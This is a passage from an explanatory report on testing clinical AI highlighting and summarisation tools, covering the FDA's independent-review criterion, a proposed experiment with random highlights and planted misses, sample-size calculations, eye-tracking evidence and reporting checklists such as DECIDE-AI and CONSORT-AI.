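People who give ratings may differ from those who don't. The NYU volunteers had taken part in earlier digital projects, and users rated only 4% of Scout's answers during its pilot. Ratings are not always too generous. In the Scout trial, participants thought they had performed slightly worse with the tool, but the graders found their work at least as good as without it.

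Reported trust is just as hard to interpret. If a new design raised clinicians' trust equally in correct and incorrect summaries, survey scores would improve even as over-reliance got worse.

### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, clinicians' ability to check a tool's advice also affects whether the tool is regulated as a medical device. Under a 2016 change to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate decision-support software as a device if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. One is that the software lets health professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. The others concern the software's purpose and the data it analyses.

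Source highlights could largely meet it when advice rests on a few facts in the record. If software recommends stopping apixaban because of two black stools, a link to the sentence reporting them lets the doctor confirm the fact. The doctor would still need the medical reasoning that connects the stools to the advice, and any facts that count against the advice. FDA guidance also recommends a plain-language description of how the algorithm works and the data behind it, which highlights in a patient's note can't provide.

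Highlights meant to explain a model's risk estimate would probably not be enough on their own, because a doctor cannot tell from the marked words why the model put the risk at 80% instead of 40%. This matters less for a search highlight that only marks mentions of bleeding, because it doesn't recommend anything.

The legal criterion is that clinicians are able to review the basis of a recommendation, whether or not they do, so a tool could meet it with links that its users hardly ever open.

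## How to test a highlighting tool with clinicians

None of the search experiments with clinicians compared a tool's highlights with both plain text and meaningless highlights. A study that made both comparisons and included important text the tool had missed could measure separately how much the highlights help readers and how much they mislead them. Suppose the tool searches notes for mentions of bleeding. Each reader gets a patient's record, decides whether the patient can safely restart apixaban, and writes down the decision and the findings behind it.

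### Three versions of every record

Researchers would prepare each record as plain text, with the tool's highlights, and with the same number of highlights on randomly chosen sentences.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Tool's highlights and plain text | The overall effect of switching the tool on |
| Tool's highlights and random highlights | The effect of choosing the right sentences, since the amount of colour is the same |
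| Random highlights and plain text | The effect of colour alone, such as distraction or a false impression that someone has already checked the record |

The version with random highlights is worth including because colour can influence people even when it carries no information, as Lai and Tan found with randomly shaded words. If random highlights also made doctors finish sooner, part of the time the tool saves would come from careless reading.

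However, readers would easily recognise purely random highlights. An average admission in the Danish evaluation had about 750 sentences. Eight of these concerned bleeding, and the tool would mark 21. If 21 marks were placed at random, about four records in five would have no correct mark, and readers would soon ignore the highlights. Researchers could make the random marks more believable by drawing them from the same sections as the tool's marks and matching their length. They would also have to describe both kinds of highlight in the same words and tell readers afterwards that some were random. An ethics committee would need to approve this plan.

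### Records with a known miss

Some test records must include a sentence that the tool doesn't highlight but that clinicians need to make the right decision. An example is a mention of black, tarry stools in a record where nothing else suggests a recent bleed.

The cleanest method is to take a sentence that the tool normally marks and remove the mark for half the readers. Everyone then reads the same sentence, so any difference in how often they find it comes from the mark. But such a sentence may be easier to notice than one the tool actually misses, so the study should also include real misses, which developers can collect from labelled records. The Danish model's evaluation would have supplied about 280. These sentences must also stay unmarked in the random version for the comparison to be valid.

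Keeping the tool's error rate realistic is harder. At the Danish model's miss rate of 6.3%, and with three sentences about bleeding in a typical record, a reader would need about 53 records to meet ten misses, which would take almost nine hours at ten minutes a record. Putting a miss in every record would be quicker, but readers might notice and stop trusting the highlights, which would hide the over-reliance the study is meant to measure. A miss in one record out of five or six would match the model's real performance. False marks should also appear at their usual rate, which for this tool is about two out of every three marks.

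### What to measure

Timing should run from when the clinician opens the record to when they submit a decision, so that it includes time spent checking the highlights. Clinicians should be free to finish early. Half the records could have a strict time limit, to test whether highlights help most when clinicians are hurried.

The study should report recall, the share of relevant sentences that readers find, separately for marked and unmarked sentences, because overall recall can rise even when readers miss more of the unmarked ones. For the version without highlights, researchers would group the sentences by whether the tool would have marked them.

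Readers should describe their findings in their own words, so that they cannot score well just by copying the tool's highlights. Scorers can also judge typed answers without knowing which version the reader saw.

To score decisions, a panel of doctors would read each full record without time pressure and agree on the acceptable answers before the study began. Reliance on a wrong tool is the share of readers who make the unsafe decision when the tool leaves the crucial sentence unmarked, minus the share who make it with plain text. Subtracting the plain-text share accounts for the fact that some doctors would overlook the black stools even without highlighting. If the tool also gives advice, readers must record a first answer before seeing the advice so researchers can calculate the two reliance rates.

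### Order, washout and blinding

Readers differ greatly in skill, so it helps to have everyone use all three versions, on different records. Researchers would divide the records into three equally difficult sets and rotate the versions:

| Readers | Record set 1 | Record set 2 | Record set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Plain | Tool | Random |
| Group 2 | Tool | Random | Plain |
| Group 3 | Random | Plain | Tool |

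This counterbalancing spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across the versions, and nobody reads the same record twice. However, two groups see random highlights immediately after the tool's highlights, while no group sees the tool's highlights immediately after random ones. Using all six possible orders would fix this imbalance.

A washout is a break between sessions that lets the effects of one version fade before the next. It is needed because readers can carry habits from one session to another, even though no record repeats and they can't rely on memory of its contents. For example, a doctor who has just learned to ignore random highlights may also ignore the tool's. Researchers can check whether the break was long enough by comparing readers who had plain text first with those who had it last. If those who had it last find less in similar records, fatigue or a habit of skimming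 may have carried over.

Readers can see whether a record has highlights, but the study can keep them from knowing which highlights are random and which records contain a planted miss. The invitations for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* likewise did not mention that some of the assistant's answers would be wrong. Two people should score the typed answers independently, after someone has removed phrases that reveal the highlighting, such as "the yellow sentence".

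### How many readers

The main question is whether highlighting makes doctors find less of the unmarked content. It is reasonable to design the study to detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share they find. This size fits earlier results: unaided Danish doctors found 61% of mentions, and Levy and colleagues' annotators found 16 percentage points less of the unmarked content when they had suggestions.

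Each time a reader meets one of these sentences and either finds or misses it counts as one judgement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.45, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 judgements per arm.

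The formula assumes the judgements are independent. Ten judgements from one reader resemble one another, so they carry less information than ten from different readers. The correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's judgements. For ten judgements per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The study then needs about 323 judgements per arm, or 33 readers.

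| Fall in recall | Judgements per reader | Correlation | Judgements per arm | Readers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 10 | 0.1 | 323 | 33 |
| 60% to 45% | 20 | 0.1 | 493 | 25 |
| 60% to 45% | 2 | 0.1 | 187 | 94 |
| 60% to 45% | 10 | 0.3 | 629 | 63 |
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 731 | 74 |

Doubling the work per reader reduces the number of readers needed by only eight. Ten typical records contain about two misses at the Danish tool's error rate, so the row with two judgements per reader shows how many more readers a study needs if it uses typical records.

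These figures assume that each reader sees only one version, so three arms of 33 would take 99 readers. The search experiments had between 3 and 35 readers. With seven readers per arm, about the size of the two Danish groups, and ten judgements per reader, a study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the fall. The dermatology experiment had 46 physicians but tested resistance to wrong advice in just 48 decisions. Larger studies are possible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians for their X-ray study.

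The rotating design could need far fewer readers, because it compares each reader's judgements across versions. If highlighting affected everyone equally, it would need 170 × (1 − 0.1) = 153 judgements per version, or 16 readers. But each reader would have to judge ten misses in each of the three versions, which takes about five hours even if every ten-minute record contains a miss. Some doctors will also trust highlights more than others, so 33 readers in total is a safer target. The study should also use many varied planted sentences, because if every reader judged the same ten, the result might depend on peculiarities of those sentences.

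### What eye-tracking can add

A doctor who fails to report an unmarked sentence may have skipped it or may have read it without seeing its importance. In the formula for what a reader finds, skipping the sentence lowers c, and missing its importance lowers u. We can't tell which happened from recall alone, but a record of where the doctor looked can help. A designer might delay the highlights if doctors are skipping the text, but that may not be enough if they read it and dismiss it.

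Eye-tracking directly records only where clinicians look, which does not prove that they understood what they saw or acted on it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes diagnosis from medical images as a mixture of perception, memory, problem-solving and decision-making.

An intensive-care experiment shows both the value and the limits of eye tracking. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin. Each physician chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, saw a recommendation supposedly made by AI with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. Physicians fixated on the advice screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe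 and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the explanations 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but this difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to establish whether it was real.

How often physicians looked at the screen was not clearly related to how much they followed the advice. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness also did not match how much they looked at it, which is another reason not to rely on surveys. The eye-tracking glasses could not track some physicians' pupils reliably, so the researchers had to exclude those physicians. A highlighting study could therefore use eye-tracking with a subgroup and base its main result on what readers report.

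### Do artificial tests miss what matters?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that research on clinical AI depends too heavily on four measures: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Their position paper offers arguments and examples but no new data. They object that most experiments treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting advice, whereas doctors often follow part of it. They also object that experiments give the AI a role it may not have in practice. Advice that seems useful in a test may be unnecessary on the ward if it appears after the doctor has placed the order.

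They also object that the AI's task is usually only one part of the doctor's job. A wrong suggestion might still lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. In the apixaban study, a doctor might miss the black stools but order a blood count before restarting the drug, and a low result could reveal the bleed. Scoring the first decision would count this as a failure, even though the patient came to no harm. A tool may also help in ways nobody planned to measure, such as by giving a doctor an explanation to use when justifying a decision to a colleague.

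These are good reasons to doubt a simple agreement score, but they are weaker objections to planting known misses in a test. On a ward, nobody knows which relevant sentences a tool missed unless someone rereads the whole record, and a researcher who knew of a dangerous omission could not ethically wait to see whether the doctor noticed. Nagendran and colleagues add that conditions in a real hospital vary so much that a standardised experiment would need a prohibitively large sample. They see simulation as a first step before larger studies in real care.

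Planting errors has a recent precedent in *Bridging the experience gap*, a simulation study that ran in Guangdong from September 2025 to March 2026. In five of its scenarios, the investigators wrote wrong AI advice for junior anaesthetists.

Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon reliance measures. They recommend placing them in more realistic tasks, for example by having radiologists write a diagnosis as free text. The apixaban study could likewise let doctors order tests or postpone the decision, and score the whole plan. Where the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can also measure partial reliance. Nagendran and colleagues used

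influence of the advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

A physician who first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw advice to give 300 and settled on 150 would score 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it fully.

A simulation in which the tool deliberately leaves important text unhighlighted can show whether highlighting causes dangerous oversights. But a hospital needs to observe ordinary use to learn whether doctors will keep using the tool after the first week and what they will do with any time it saves.

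### What to report

Two checklists cover the later stages of testing. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for early, small-scale studies in which clinicians use an AI tool to make decisions that affect real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report how they trained users, how the output appeared on screen, when and why users departed from the tool's recommendations, and how any errors affected care. A comparison group is optional because studies at this stage are usually too small to prove a benefit. The checklist leaves out users' trust because the experts who wrote it found no accepted way to measure trust.

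*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 25 in CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. The added items include the algorithm's version, how poor or missing data were handled, and how the algorithm's output contributed to decisions. A report on a highlighting trial would therefore state the cut-off for highlighting text and what happened to scanned letters that the software could not read. CONSORT has since been updated, so researchers should combine these additions with the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025).

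In CONSORT-AI, Liu and colleagues ask investigators to report the results of any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they didn't do one. Investigators can define what counts as an error, so a trial of highlights could follow the guideline while counting only wrongly highlighted text. The protocol should therefore define missed relevant text as an error from the start. Both checklists set standards for reporting, so a badly designed study can still meet them.

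*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 20 of 74 trial reports included the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. When a language model chooses the highlights, those instructions help determine what it leaves unmarked.

### Design changes worth testing

Showing highlights only after a first read could keep doctors from skipping unmarked text. The doctors in Laursen and colleagues' experiment worked in this order, but they had up to 20 minutes in total, and no group had highlights from the start. A direct test would give three groups the same total time. One would have highlights throughout, another would get them halfway through, and the third would read plain text twice. If the second group found more unmarked sentences than the first, the delay would be worthwhile. Comparison with the third group would show how much of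 the total gain came from a second reading.

Another option is to mark passages about which the software is uncertain. A search tool could show borderline sentences in a paler colour, so that fewer relevant sentences stay completely unmarked. The closest result comes from Bedi and colleagues' flags on possibly unsupported summary sentences. A language model rates each sentence five times, and the software flags those with a low average. To set the cut-off, the developers choose an acceptable risk, such as 15%, that a summary contains an unsupported sentence without a flag. They then try cut-offs on documents with known errors and keep the one with the fewest flags that satisfies

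(number of documents with an unflagged error + 1) ÷ (number of documents + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 documents, at most 51 may contain an unflagged error. On summaries of hospital notes, this method flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per summary and caught 86% of unsupported sentences.

The flags did not clearly change what clinicians corrected. The three clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of unsupported sentences when flags were on and 47% when they were off. But with flags on, they corrected 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. The flags therefore probably do not explain the improvement. The flagged sentences may have been harder to judge, so a better test would flag the same sentence for some readers and not for others.

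Marking uncertain source text can also leave clinicians with so much marked text to read that the marks help little. To limit missed omissions to the same 15%, Bedi and colleagues' software had to flag between 62% and 72% of the source sentences in their three collections of long documents.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* suggests that tools with source highlights warn readers when the search found only weak evidence, show whether a passage proves an answer or only covers the same subject, and require a check before the reader changes an answer. It also proposes an experiment in which right and wrong answers each appear with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Researchers would control the quality of the evidence instead of relying on physicians' ratings of it, and could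 measure how much more likely physicians are to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a passage that only matches the topic.
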